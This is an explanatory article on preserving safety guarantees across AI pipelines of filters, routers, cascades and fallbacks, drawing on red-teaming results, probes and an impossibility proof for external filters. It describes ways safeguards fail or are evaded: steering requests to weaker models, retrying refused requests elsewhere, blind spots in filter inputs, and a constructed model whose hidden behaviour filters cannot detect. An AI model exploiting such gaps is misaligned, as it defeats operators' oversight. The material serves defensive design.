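# Keeping safety properties intact when cheaper models filter, route or answer requests

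## How a request passes through several models

Many AI services that look like one chatbot are chains of several machine-learning models. Some are large language models, which write the text a user reads. Others are much smaller, such as a classifier that screens messages for misuse or a component that picks which language model will answer. A pipeline is all the models and checks a request can pass through before an answer comes back. A stage is one component of the pipeline, and a path is one possible sequence of stages from request to answer. The answering model is the language model whose text the user receives, and it can change from one request to the next. Developers still tend to test models one at a time, but a finding that one model withholds help with chemical weapons does not show that another model in the pipeline will also withhold it.

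The main reason to combine models is cost. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the prices of twelve commercial language models and found that input to OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about 150 times as much as input to GPT-J, a small model. They estimated that a small business with 360,000 customer questions a month would have paid about $21,000 to have GPT-4 answer them all. Those models are now out of date, but the idea of saving the expensive model for requests that need it is still in use. Small models also reply faster. Microsoft's Foundry cloud service offers a "model router" that picks a language model for each prompt, and Microsoft lists shorter average waiting times as a reason to use it. Other models are added to protect against misuse. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), classifiers that separate safe from unsafe content have long been a primary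 layer of defence, alongside training the language models themselves to respond safely.

A router can have many models to choose from. Microsoft's has 28, according to the company's *How to run evals for the model router* (2026). OpenAI's documentation describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router between them, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) says this makes it unclear what "model" refers to.

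### Following one conversation

A pipeline might have a filter at the front, a router, a small and a large answering model, and a check on the finished answer. Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The filter scores the message between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a request for help with chemical harm. The score is 0.2, below the operator's threshold of 0.5, so the message passes. The router rates the question as easy and sends it to the small model, so the large model doesn't run. The small model lists the products and warns about the gases. The output check scores that answer as harmless, and the user receives it.

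Suppose the user then asks why the gas forms. This message also passes the filter, but the router rates it as harder and picks the large model, which continues a conversation whose first reply it did not write. In a third message, the user asks about collecting the gas instead of avoiding it. The filter scores this message 0.7 and flags it. Depending on the design, the service may then refuse, run a slower and better filter, or hand the message to a different answering model.

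*MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that 41% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of a million real chatbot interactions, run to more than one turn, but that most routers use only the current input. A question such as "what should I eat?" then reaches the router without the earlier discussion of COVID symptoms that gives it its meaning. Microsoft's router does receive the conversation history.

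### What each stage decides

A filter, also called a safety classifier, passes, blocks or escalates a request or an answer. A filter placed before the answering model can block a request before any model writes a reply, which costs the operator very little. A filter placed after the answering model can stop a finished reply from reaching the user. The operator has already paid to generate that reply, but the filter can score the actual text instead of predicting it from the request.

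Escalation means sending a case from a stage that uses little compute to one that uses more. In a cascade, each stage after the first runs only if the previous one escalates the case. OpenAI runs a cascade of filters for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers first pick out content related to the subject, and a reasoning model named Safety Reasoner then reviews only that content against a detailed written policy. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computation in some launches. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is another cascade of filters.

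A router chooses the answering model before any answer exists, from an eligible pool, the set of models the operator allows it to use. Xue and colleagues write the choice as a trade-off. For each model in the pool the router predicts the quality Q of the answer and its cost C, and it picks the model with the largest value of

(1 − λ) · Q − λ · C

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much weight the operator puts on saving money. Say the small model has a predicted quality of 0.80 at a cost of 0.10, and the large model 0.90 at a cost of 0.60. With λ at 0.5 the small model wins by 0.35 to 0.15. With λ at 0.1 the large one wins by 0.75 to 0.71. A change in the budget has moved the request to another model, and neither term of the formula measures harm. Microsoft offers a similar dial as three modes, named Cost, Balanced and Quality. Its router has blind spots as well: InfoQ (2026)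 reports that it accepts images but chooses on the text alone. It also charges for processing the prompt on top of the chosen model's price, which eats into the saving.

A cascade decides whether to use a stronger model after a cheaper one has answered. A scoring function estimates whether the answer is reliable, and the request escalates only if the score is too low. Chen and colleagues tested a cascade on the task of telling from a news headline which way the gold price was heading. GPT-J answered first, and the system returned its answer if the score exceeded 0.96. Otherwise J1-L, another inexpensive model, answered with a threshold of 0.37, and GPT-4 handled the remaining requests. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheaper models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong. Because the score estimates correctness, however, such a cascade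 can return a small model's competent answer to a prohibited request without escalating.

Running a simpler model first is an old idea. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) detected faces with a cascade whose first stage could discard 60% of non-faces while keeping every face in a validation set. *FrugalGPT* brought the idea to language models in 2023, and companies such as OpenAI now run cascades in commercial products.

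A router can choose from a broad pool of models but cannot revise its choice after seeing the answer, while a conventional cascade can reject an answer but cannot freely choose the next model (*RLCascadeRouter*, 2026). Some designs therefore combine the two. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) groups similar requests and routes each group to its most cost-effective model, then runs a classifier over the cheaper models' answers and escalates the weak ones. Answers from a strong model skip the classifier, according to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026). This is a sensible way to save money on quality checks, but an operator who relied on the same classifier to catch harmful text would have no such check on the strong model's answers.

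A fallback sends a declined or failed request to a different answering model, which need not be stronger or more expensive. An outage can trigger a fallback, and Microsoft advises customers to keep at least two models in the pool for this reason. A flag from a filter can also trigger one, so that another model answers a request that might otherwise have been refused. Anthropic does this for some requests to its Claude models.

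### What the error rates count

Recall is the share of harmful requests that a filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 95 harmful requests and misses 5. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so more than 90% of the requests it flags are harmless. This is a good reason to send flagged requests to a second, more careful filter before blocking anyone. Lowering the first filter's threshold would catch more harmful requests but also flag more harmless ones.

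Face detection is similarly lopsided, with at most a few dozen faces among some 50,000 regions to check in an image. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones therefore tuned each stage to miss almost no faces and to accept a moderate number of false alarms that later stages could reject. Later stages can't correct an early miss because they never receive the case.

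The attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the prohibited answer, depends on both the filter and the answering model. Suppose testers make 200 attempts and the filter stops 190, a recall of 95%. If the large model receives the remaining 10 and refuses 8, 2 succeed and the attack success rate is 1%. If the small model receives the same 10 and refuses only 2, 8 succeed and the rate is 4%, although the filter's recall is unchanged.

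Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to tune a component and the cases it handles in use. Suppose 20 of the day's 100 harmful requests arrive in a language that was rare in the filter's tuning data, and the filter catches 60% of them. It still catches 95% of the other 80, so it catches 12 plus 76, or 88 in total. Misses have risen from 5 to 12, although the filter has not changed.

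The pipeline itself causes some of the distribution shift. The second stage of a cascade receives only what the first passes on. Viola and Jones found that these cases are harder than typical ones, so later stages raise more false alarms at a given detection rate. A filter that did well alone on ordinary traffic can therefore do worse as the second stage. Distribution shift can also affect routers, and Moslem and Kelleher found few routing methods that had been explicitly tested under it.

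### What a test of one model establishes

To verify a safety property of one model, testers fix the model version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which come before the user's message) and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Then they send the model a set of requests, grade the answers and count the failures. The 1% in the example above is such a result, and it holds for the large model behind that filter, with that system prompt and those settings, on attempts like the ones the testers tried.

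If a router sends 70% of requests to the small model, which nobody tested, the test result covers at most the other 30%. Those are the requests the router rates as difficult, not a random sample, and a hostile request can be short and look easy. If all ten attempts that get past the filter look easy, the small model receives them all and the attack success rate of the service is 4%, four times the figure in the test report.

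Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that evaluations should cover the whole deployed system, including its rules for calling a larger model, verifying an answer or declining to give one. They write that a router may predict average preference accurately and still send "exactly the wrong high-severity cases to the cheap path". Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it doesn't establish how often this happens, but it can happen because dangerous requests are so rare that they barely affect an average.

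The settings can change along with the model. In documentation from late 2025, Microsoft warns that some reasoning models do not support temperature or top_p, which both control randomness, and that the router ignores the customer's values for them when it selects one of those models. An operator who tested at a low temperature will therefore get that temperature only when the router selects a model that supports it.

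Conversation history is harder to hold fixed. Xue and colleagues observe that existing collections of chatbot conversations generally record replies from only one model in each dialogue. Tests built from these collections would not give a model a history containing another model's replies, as happens when the large model receives the second message about cleaning products.

The mismatch can also make a service look worse than it is, because a model tested without its filters will answer some requests that the full pipeline would have stopped. Operators can at least measure how much of their traffic a test result could apply to. Microsoft's router includes the answering model's name in every response, so operators can log that field and calculate the share of requests that went to the tested model.

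## Stating the safety property for the whole pipeline

Before choosing any filter or router, the builder of a pipeline has to write down what must be true of every answer the pipeline serves, whichever model wrote it. One such property is "No user receives instructions for making a chemical weapon," which needs no change when the operator adds or removes a model. "The large model refuses to help with chemical weapons" is too narrow because it describes only one component. The builder then has to list every path a request can take to an answer.

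### Listing the paths

The pipeline in the cleaning-products example has two ordinary paths, one through each answering model. It has more if the service skips the front filter or the output check when either takes too long, and tries the other model when the first one fails. The front filter runs or doesn't, the router picks the small or the large model, that model or the other one answers, and the output check runs or doesn't. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths, and on four of them the service skips both the front filter and the output check.

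Fallback settings create many such paths. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, and its *Model Fallbacks* documentation lists errors that can send a request to a fallback model, including downtime, rate limits, a conversation too long for the first model, and a moderation flag. By default, any error triggers the fallback, so a developer who added a second model to cover outages may also be sending it requests that moderation rejected. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, which documents similar software, describes a separate switch for testing content-policy fallbacks. Since version 1.85.0, the switch has worked only in direct calls to the router, not in requests sent through LiteLLM's proxy server.

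Other paths involve no error. A service may move a heavy user to a smaller model once the user reaches a usage limit. It may return an answer cached from an earlier request, which a filter checked under the rules in force then or did not check at all. An agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, may hand parts of the task to sub-agents that run on small models. Tests on a lightly loaded system would also miss a path that Abbas and colleagues describe, in which a system close to its resource limit may cut the context short or disable a verifier.

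Working backwards from the user helps. For each component that can put text on the user's screen or into another model's input, the operator asks which events can cause it to do so and which filters run in between.

### Five kinds of property

The simplest kind of safety property bans certain content, so that no user ever receives a given kind of text. A single answer can violate the ban, and a reviewer can check for violations one answer at a time.

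A bound on the rate of violations is weaker and easier to test. It might allow a prohibited answer to at most one harmful request in 10,000. Abbas and colleagues write such bounds as p ≤ ε, with a separate limit ε for each class of critical failure. They treat these limits as fixed, so no saving elsewhere can justify exceeding one. They also want each limit to hold within every affected group of users, since a service can meet it on average while failing one group far more often.

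Equal treatment of equal requests means that two people who ask for the same thing get the same help. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) use a precise version, which starts from an agreed measure of how different two people are for the purpose at hand. The difference between the two people's outcomes may be at most α times that measure, where α is a fixed number. Because the property compares two cases, a single answer can't show that it has been violated.

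Some properties concern a whole conversation or agent run. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Either action is harmless alone, but the rule depends on their order, so a filter that sees one step at a time cannot apply it.

Lastly, a capability ceiling requires that no user get more help in a given domain than a stated weaker model can give. An operator might set one for virology, with an older model as the reference. The ceiling would still allow any help the older model could have given. It is harder to check than a ban on the subject because it covers everything a user can gather across several conversations.

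In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) distinguish between properties that hold or fail for each run of a system and hyperproperties, which hold or fail for the whole set of runs. For example, "the average response time in each run is below one second" is a property of single runs, while "the average over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty. Content bans and rules about a single conversation are properties of single runs. Rates, equal treatment and a limit on what a user can gather across conversations need more than one run to judge.

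### What blocking preserves

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that such monitors can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", and that ruling out some of a program's possible runs never breaks a rule of that form. A filter that only blocks is such a monitor, although it makes mistakes, so adding one to a pipeline that already satisfies a content ban can't make the pipeline violate the ban. Two monitors in a row enforce both of their rules.

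This result is modest because an unreliable filter preserves a ban that already holds but does not establish one. The result also does not guarantee that the system stays useful. Schneider gives the extreme case of a monitor that permits no runs, which satisfies every ban but makes the system worthless.

A system can stop satisfying a hyperproperty when some of its possible behaviours are removed. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among them. It satisfies the rule that the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on the secret. If the system is restricted to outputting the secret bit, it breaks the rule, even though it does nothing it couldn't do before. Equal treatment can fail in the same way. If two users ask the same question in different dialects and a filter blocks one of them, the users no longer get equal help, even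 though the filter has added no harmful text.

Whether a filter can raise the violation rate depends on the rate's denominator. Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers to 1,000 requests and ten are violations. A new filter blocks 200 harmless answers and misses all ten violations. The rate per request is still 1%, but the rate per answer served has risen to 10 in 800, or 1.25%. If the operator states the bound per request, blocking harmless answers doesn't raise the rate.

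A rule about a whole conversation still holds if blocking a request ends the conversation. If the user can continue, the answering model receives a history with a refusal in the middle, which tests on uninterrupted conversations don't cover.

### What routing and retrying can break

Since the 1990s, as *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) recounts, software researchers have studied parts that work alone and clash when combined.

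A router preserves a content ban only if every model it can choose satisfies the ban on every input that model can receive, including conversations another model began. Models differ in how readily they give prohibited help, and one exception is enough to break the ban. The same condition applies to a cascade that can return either model's answer, but not to speculative decoding, in which a large model checks the words a small one drafts.

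Retrying on refusal is worse. Suppose a service tries three models in turn until one answers, and that individually they would comply with 2%, 2% and 5% of prohibited requests. The chain refuses a request only if all three models refuse it. It complies with 5% of prohibited requests if the third model complies with every one that either of the others would answer, and with 9% if no two models comply with the same request. The chain is therefore at least as permissive as its most permissive member. Putting a stricter model at the front doesn't help, because the requests it refuses go to the next model.

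Equal treatment can fail under routing even if every stage is fair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that fair classifiers can combine into an unfair system, and that a designer can sometimes build a fair system from unfair parts. Dwork and colleagues later found that the unfairness in a two-stage pipeline can be arbitrarily large. In one of their examples, a company divides its staff into teams and picks one team at random, so everyone has the same chance of selection. It then gives every member of the chosen team a bonus if the team is A and nothing if it is B. The second rule treats teammates alike, but people in team B can't get a bonus, however similar they are to people in team A. A router can create the same kind of unfairness by sending similar users to different models, even if each model treats its own users alike.

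Routers do sort people in this way, although the measured effect is small so far. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (Koul, 2026) tested a router that sends longer texts to stronger models, using 37,704 sentences by learners of English, each paired with a corrected version. Both versions went to the same level in the great majority of pairs, but the router sent the learner's version to a weaker model in 1,272 pairs and to a stronger one in 474. Learners often leave out articles and prepositions, which makes their sentences shorter. Routers based on readability or grammatical depth tended to favour the learners instead.

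Koul also tested whether routing made answers less accurate, using 279 factual questions in standard English and two other varieties, and found no significant loss from the routing itself. The models themselves accounted for a larger loss. The strongest, a Claude model, answered 60% of the questions correctly in standard English and 48% in Indian English.

An operator who promises equal treatment also has to say what should be equal. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) examined services that escalate a request when a small model has low confidence in its answer. Ranking all requests by confidence gave some languages more access to the large model than others. Equal quotas for each language remove that gap by construction, and in seven of nine settings they made no statistically detectable difference to overall accuracy. But equal access does not ensure equally good answers, and the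 paper recommends reporting access and answer quality separately.

For conversations and agent runs, good results on individual stages are weak evidence that the whole pipeline is safe. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that several defences may work separately but fail together over a long interaction. It also raises the question of whether safety rules survive when a system summarises, translates or compresses text. For example, if one sub-agent reads a confidential file and passes a summary to another without identifying the source, the second lacks the information needed to apply a rule against sending that summary.

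Limiting what each model can do may not limit what a user can do by combining several. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. In the counterexample, each agent has one capability, and the two combined produce the forbidden third. Spera says the example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have long known of similar cases. Spera also works at a company and has filed a provisional patent on the method. In 900 recorded or benchmark tasks involving several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more things at once. This suggests that such steps are common, but it isn't evidence that dangerous combinations are common.

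Spera's definitions also imply that a combination of models stays under the ceiling if the reference model can do everything that each model in the pool can do, because the reference can then also do whatever follows from combining them. A lower average score is not enough, because one model may be strong where the other is weak, and a user who consults both could then exceed the reference.

The table gives the result for each kind of property and each operation.

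| Property | Filter that only blocks | Router | Retrying on refusal | Splitting a task among sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain content | Survives | Survives if every eligible model satisfies it | Survives if every model in the chain satisfies it | Survives if every model that can write the final answer satisfies it |
| Bound on the rate of violations | Survives if the rate is per request | Survives if every path meets the bound on its own traffic | Can fail even if each model meets the bound | Needs a new measurement |
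| Equal treatment of equal requests | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Property of a whole conversation or run | Survives if the block ends the run | Can fail when models continue each other's work | Can fail | Can fail when context is lost |
| Capability ceiling | Survives | Survives if the reference model can do all that each eligible model can | Same condition, for every model in the chain | Same condition, for every sub-agent and its tools |

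### Adding up the rates

If w is the share of requests that take a given path and r is the rate of violations among those requests, the average rate for the whole pipeline is

V = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

with one term for each of the n paths. As an illustration, suppose 90% of traffic goes to a small model with a violation rate of 2%, and 10% to a large model with a rate of 0.2%. Then V = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 1.82%. If testers verified only the large model, the true rate is about nine times the figure in their report.

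Rare paths can matter too. If 0.5% of requests go to a backup model during outages, and that model has a rate of 10%, that path adds 0.05 percentage points, more than twice what the large model contributes.

Each rate has to be measured on the requests that take that path. If the 2% is the small model's rate on all requests, but the router sends it only easy ones, on which its rate is 0.5%, then V is 0.47%. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) makes a related point about routers meant to reduce harm. Expected harm is linear in the traffic shares, so no fixed mixture of models can do better than always using the safest one. A router can do better only by choosing a model based on each request's content.

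The average describes users who take whatever path they are given. A user who can influence the path can steer toward the worst one, so for that user the rate in the example is 2%, ten times the verified figure. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) found that small changes of wording can change which model a router picks. Bhatti and Vaddina include an attacker who can steer requests to the cheap branch among the threats they consider. An operator therefore needs V for ordinary traffic and the largest r, measured with hostile requests, for users who can influence the path.

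### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to prove that software made of several components meets its specification. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour that holds if the assumption does. The engineer proves each guarantee separately, then checks that the neighbouring components make each assumption true.

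The large model in the example might have the guarantee "at most 0.2% of answers are violations". This guarantee would assume that the front filter has run, that the operator's system prompt is in place, and that the model itself wrote all earlier replies in the conversation. The first assumption fails if the filter times out, and the third fails if a router switches models mid-conversation. The model may still behave well in both cases, but the 0.2% guarantee no longer applies. Writing down the assumptions shows which paths need their own tests.

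*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to guarantees that hold only with some probability. This position paper concerns agents, such as service robots, with three layers of checks that must all hold. If the layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the whole is safe with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. Three layers at 99% each therefore give at least 97%, whether or not their failures are independent. The exact probability is the product of the probability that the first layer holds, the probability that the second holds given the first, and the probability that the third holds given both.

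Those conditional probabilities are the difficult part because each stage changes the set of inputs that the next one receives. A proof covers every input that meets its assumption, but a measured rate is an average over a particular set of inputs. If a model fails on 1% of all requests and a router sends it exactly those requests, it fails on all of its traffic.

Changes in traffic cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Bhatti and Vaddina used one part of a safety benchmark to choose the safest model in a pool, then compared it on the rest with the model that turned out to be safest there. When they split the requests at random, the chosen model produced harmful output 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points more often, depending on the size of the pool. When the remaining requests came from categories absent from the first part, the gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points.

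Bensalem and colleagues list further obstacles to estimating the probabilities. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so the steps aren't independent trials and the usual formulas for sampling error don't apply. Errors in the estimates also add up. If each of the three 99% figures could be off by half a point, the lower bound of 97% could be off by up to 1.5 points.

Layers built on the same language model may also fail together. If every layer must work for the system to be safe, this makes the system safer than a calculation that assumes independent failures would suggest. If either of two filters can stop a harmful request, it makes the system less safe than that calculation would suggest. For example, two filters that each miss 5% of harmful requests together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, and as much as 5% if they miss the same requests.

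In the classical method, a broken assumption voids the guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer guarantees that weaken in proportion to how far the assumption fails, but this requires a way to measure how far apart two meanings are, which nobody yet has for language models in general. An operator who replaces a model can keep the wording of its assumptions and guarantee but has to measure the probabilities again.

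## Deciding what each filter can see

A filter can enforce a policy only on text that it receives and can interpret. Suppose a service bans instructions for making chemical weapons, but its filter reads only what the user types. A request inside an attached file then reaches the answering model unchecked. Even if the operator sends the file to the filter, the filter can still misjudge it. Sending the filter more text mostly just costs more. Getting it to interpret the text as well as the answering model does is harder, because the filter is usually a much smaller model.

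### Requests, answers and whole exchanges

An input-only filter scores a request without seeing the answer. The question about dangerous cleaning products could lead to a short warning or a detailed account of the chemistry, and the filter would give it the same score either way. In a pipeline with a router, which answer the user gets may depend on which model the router picks.

An output-only filter doesn't receive the request, and many answers are hard to interpret without it. "Yes, but use twice as much and keep the lid on" could be advice about cooking rice or about producing a toxic gas.

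Separate filters for requests and answers leave a gap, because neither reads the two together. An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first scores the request alone. It then scores the answer in batches of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) and can stop the answer partway through. The service stores its computation on the request, so the classifier doesn't have to process the request again for each batch. Reading both can also clear a harmless answer. For example, a list of toxic gases is less suspicious when the request asks how to avoid them.

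### One classifier in place of two

Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Each saw only half of the exchange, and testers found ways to exploit this. In January 2026 the company published a comparison of that system with a single classifier that saw the whole exchange. The old request classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, with extra training for the task, and the old answer classifier was a smaller internal model. The new classifier also used Haiku 3.5. It needed no special training for whole exchanges, because the ordinary request classifier also worked well when it received the answer.

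Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. Without this step, a system could look more secure just because it refused more often. Red-teamers, whom Anthropic paid to attack the systems, then tried to get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key details. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

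The red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by about half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand queries. Four attacks on the old system worked on all eight questions, and the red-teamers who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the new system worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

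Two vulnerabilities are too few for a precise estimate. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would occur by chance roughly one time in five.

The old pair protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, so a difference in how readily these models refuse could also have affected the result. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the effect is unlikely to be substantial, because earlier Anthropic research found that a system's robustness depends largely on the robustness of its classifiers. Their argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't measure the effect.

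The model reading the answers was also larger than before, so some of the improvement may have come from its size rather than from the added context. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have had to test a Haiku-sized classifier that read answers alone.

The larger model also made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run, a cost that Anthropic later reduced by adding a cheaper first stage. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic in its first week of service, compared with 0.073% in the old system's first week.

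### Files, search results, memory and earlier turns

An answering model often reads much more than the current request, which may come with earlier messages, attached files, web search results and notes the service saved from previous conversations. If a user types "summarise the attached document", a filter that reads only that sentence has almost nothing to judge. A filter that accepts only text has the same problem with images.

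An agent may fetch a web page after the input filter has run, so the page enters the answering model's context unfiltered. The operator has to run a filter again after each such step or use one that monitors the run continuously. Saved notes also need to be checked again when they are reused, because the filter may have passed them in a conversation where they were harmless.

Operators can find what a filter misses by listing everything the service puts into the answering model's input and marking which items each filter also receives. The list should include each model's maximum input length. If a filter's limit is lower than the answering model's, the filter has to skip part of a long conversation or score it in pieces, and each score is then based on one piece alone.

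A filter that reads more text costs more to run and may still fail to connect one message with another. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested filters at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. In one test set, the harmful purpose of each conversation emerged only over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier and given every turn, missed 13.5% of these conversations, compared with 8.6% of short harmful prompts. It also flagged 19.7% of harmless conversations that developed in a similar way, compared with 14.1% of short harmless questions about security.

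### When the answering model understands more than the filter

Cheap filters use less computation, which limits how well they can follow difficult text. A small model may not recognise an obscure technical term or keep track of what a long program does. If the answering model can do these things, it may give a useful answer to a harmful request that the filter classified as harmless.

Kramár and colleagues gave the same classification instructions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to Flash Lite, a cheaper model. Flash Lite did slightly worse on short attack prompts, missing 11.4% of them compared with 8.6% for Flash. On very long ones, it missed 55.4% and Flash missed 6.1%. Flash was a little stricter on long prompts, flagging 0.7% of the harmless ones compared with 0.2% for Flash Lite, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. An operator who compared the models only on short prompts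 would have seen little reason to pay for Flash.

A more capable filter isn't always stricter. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most expensive of the three models in the test, missed 16.0% of short attacks and 13.4% of long ones, more than Flash in both cases. It also flagged fewer harmless security questions, so part of the difference may be in how readily each model flags a request.

When a pipeline routes requests to either a small or a large model, a filter may understand as much as the small model but much less than the large one. Tests on the small model's path can therefore overstate how well the filter protects the large model's path.

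### A proof that some filters must fail

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no fast filter outside the model can reliably catch harmful prompts. Their main theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt. Developers may query the model while training the filter, but the deployed filter lacks full access to the model's weights and architecture. The theorem also assumes that harmless prompts are highly varied and that the filter accepts them with high probability, so it cannot simply block everything.

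The theorem covers filters that run much faster than the model. If the model spends on the order of t steps on each token, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than t^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1.

The remaining assumption comes from cryptography. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many computers working in parallel. The proof uses a puzzle that asks for the value of

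r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times in a row. Someone who does know them can take a shortcut. For example, if n = 33, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. A person who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can divide 2^10 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculate 2^4 = 16 with two squarings. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can find them from n in a practical time. Cryptographers have not proved that no other shortcut exists, but long experience supports the assumption.

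Under these conditions, for any model M there exist a modified model M′ and a source of adversarial prompts such that:

- M′ responds to the adversarial prompts almost exactly as M would respond to the same harmful requests stated openly.
- M′ responds to harmless prompts in the same way as M, with very rare exceptions.
- No filter within the time limit can tell the adversarial prompts from harmless ones much better than by guessing.

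M′ has enough time to solve a puzzle that the filter can't solve, so the filter must either let the adversarial prompts through or block harmless prompts too. Ball and colleagues extend the result to any filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters slower than the model, but only if the model cooperates with the attackers through a secret or public key.

Another theorem in the paper shows that a model can produce harmful answers that no exchange classifier can distinguish from safe ones, even if the classifier reads both the prompt and the answer and has more computing power than the model. However, the proof defines harmful answers in a way that makes them very hard to detect. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when it is easy to tell from an answer whether it is harmful. Their example of a harder case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly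 recommending that a company exclude certain clients. The theorem is therefore a greater concern for bans on hidden or delayed harm than for bans on content that an expert could recognise on reading it.

Both theorems prove that bad cases exist, but they don't show that any commercial model is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The main theorem also describes how running times grow, so an operator can't use it to determine whether a filter one tenth the size of the answering model is too small. And it treats the model as untrusted, whereas a real answering model may refuse a request that the filter has missed.

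The paper's proofs support the claim that no fast external filter can guarantee safety for every possible model. Its conclusion, that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety, is broader than that. An operator can still use such a filter to reduce the rate of violations, but has to measure the reduction for each answering model. The theorems also don't apply to filters that read the model's internal workings.

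### Reading the answering model's activations

A probe is a very small classifier of that kind. As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and these are its activations. They carry information about how the model has interpreted the text so far. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the token at position t, the simplest version calculates

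p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations at that token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

This narrows the gap in understanding because the probe doesn't have to interpret the text from scratch. If the answering model recognizes a technical phrase as a reference to a nerve agent, its activations may reflect this, and the probe only has to learn which combinations of activation values indicate harm. The method also adds very little computation, since the answering model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

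Training a probe to follow an answer as the model writes it raises a difficulty. Developers usually label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe needs a score at every token. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each position a weight in the training error that depends on z, the probe's score before σ converts it:

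weight at t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z_s / τ) over all positions s)

The constant τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. Positions with low scores have almost no influence, so the probe can score the shared paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange has a large influence, which trains the probe to avoid such false alarms. The researchers also average z over 16 consecutive tokens during training so that one stray value doesn't flag the whole exchange.

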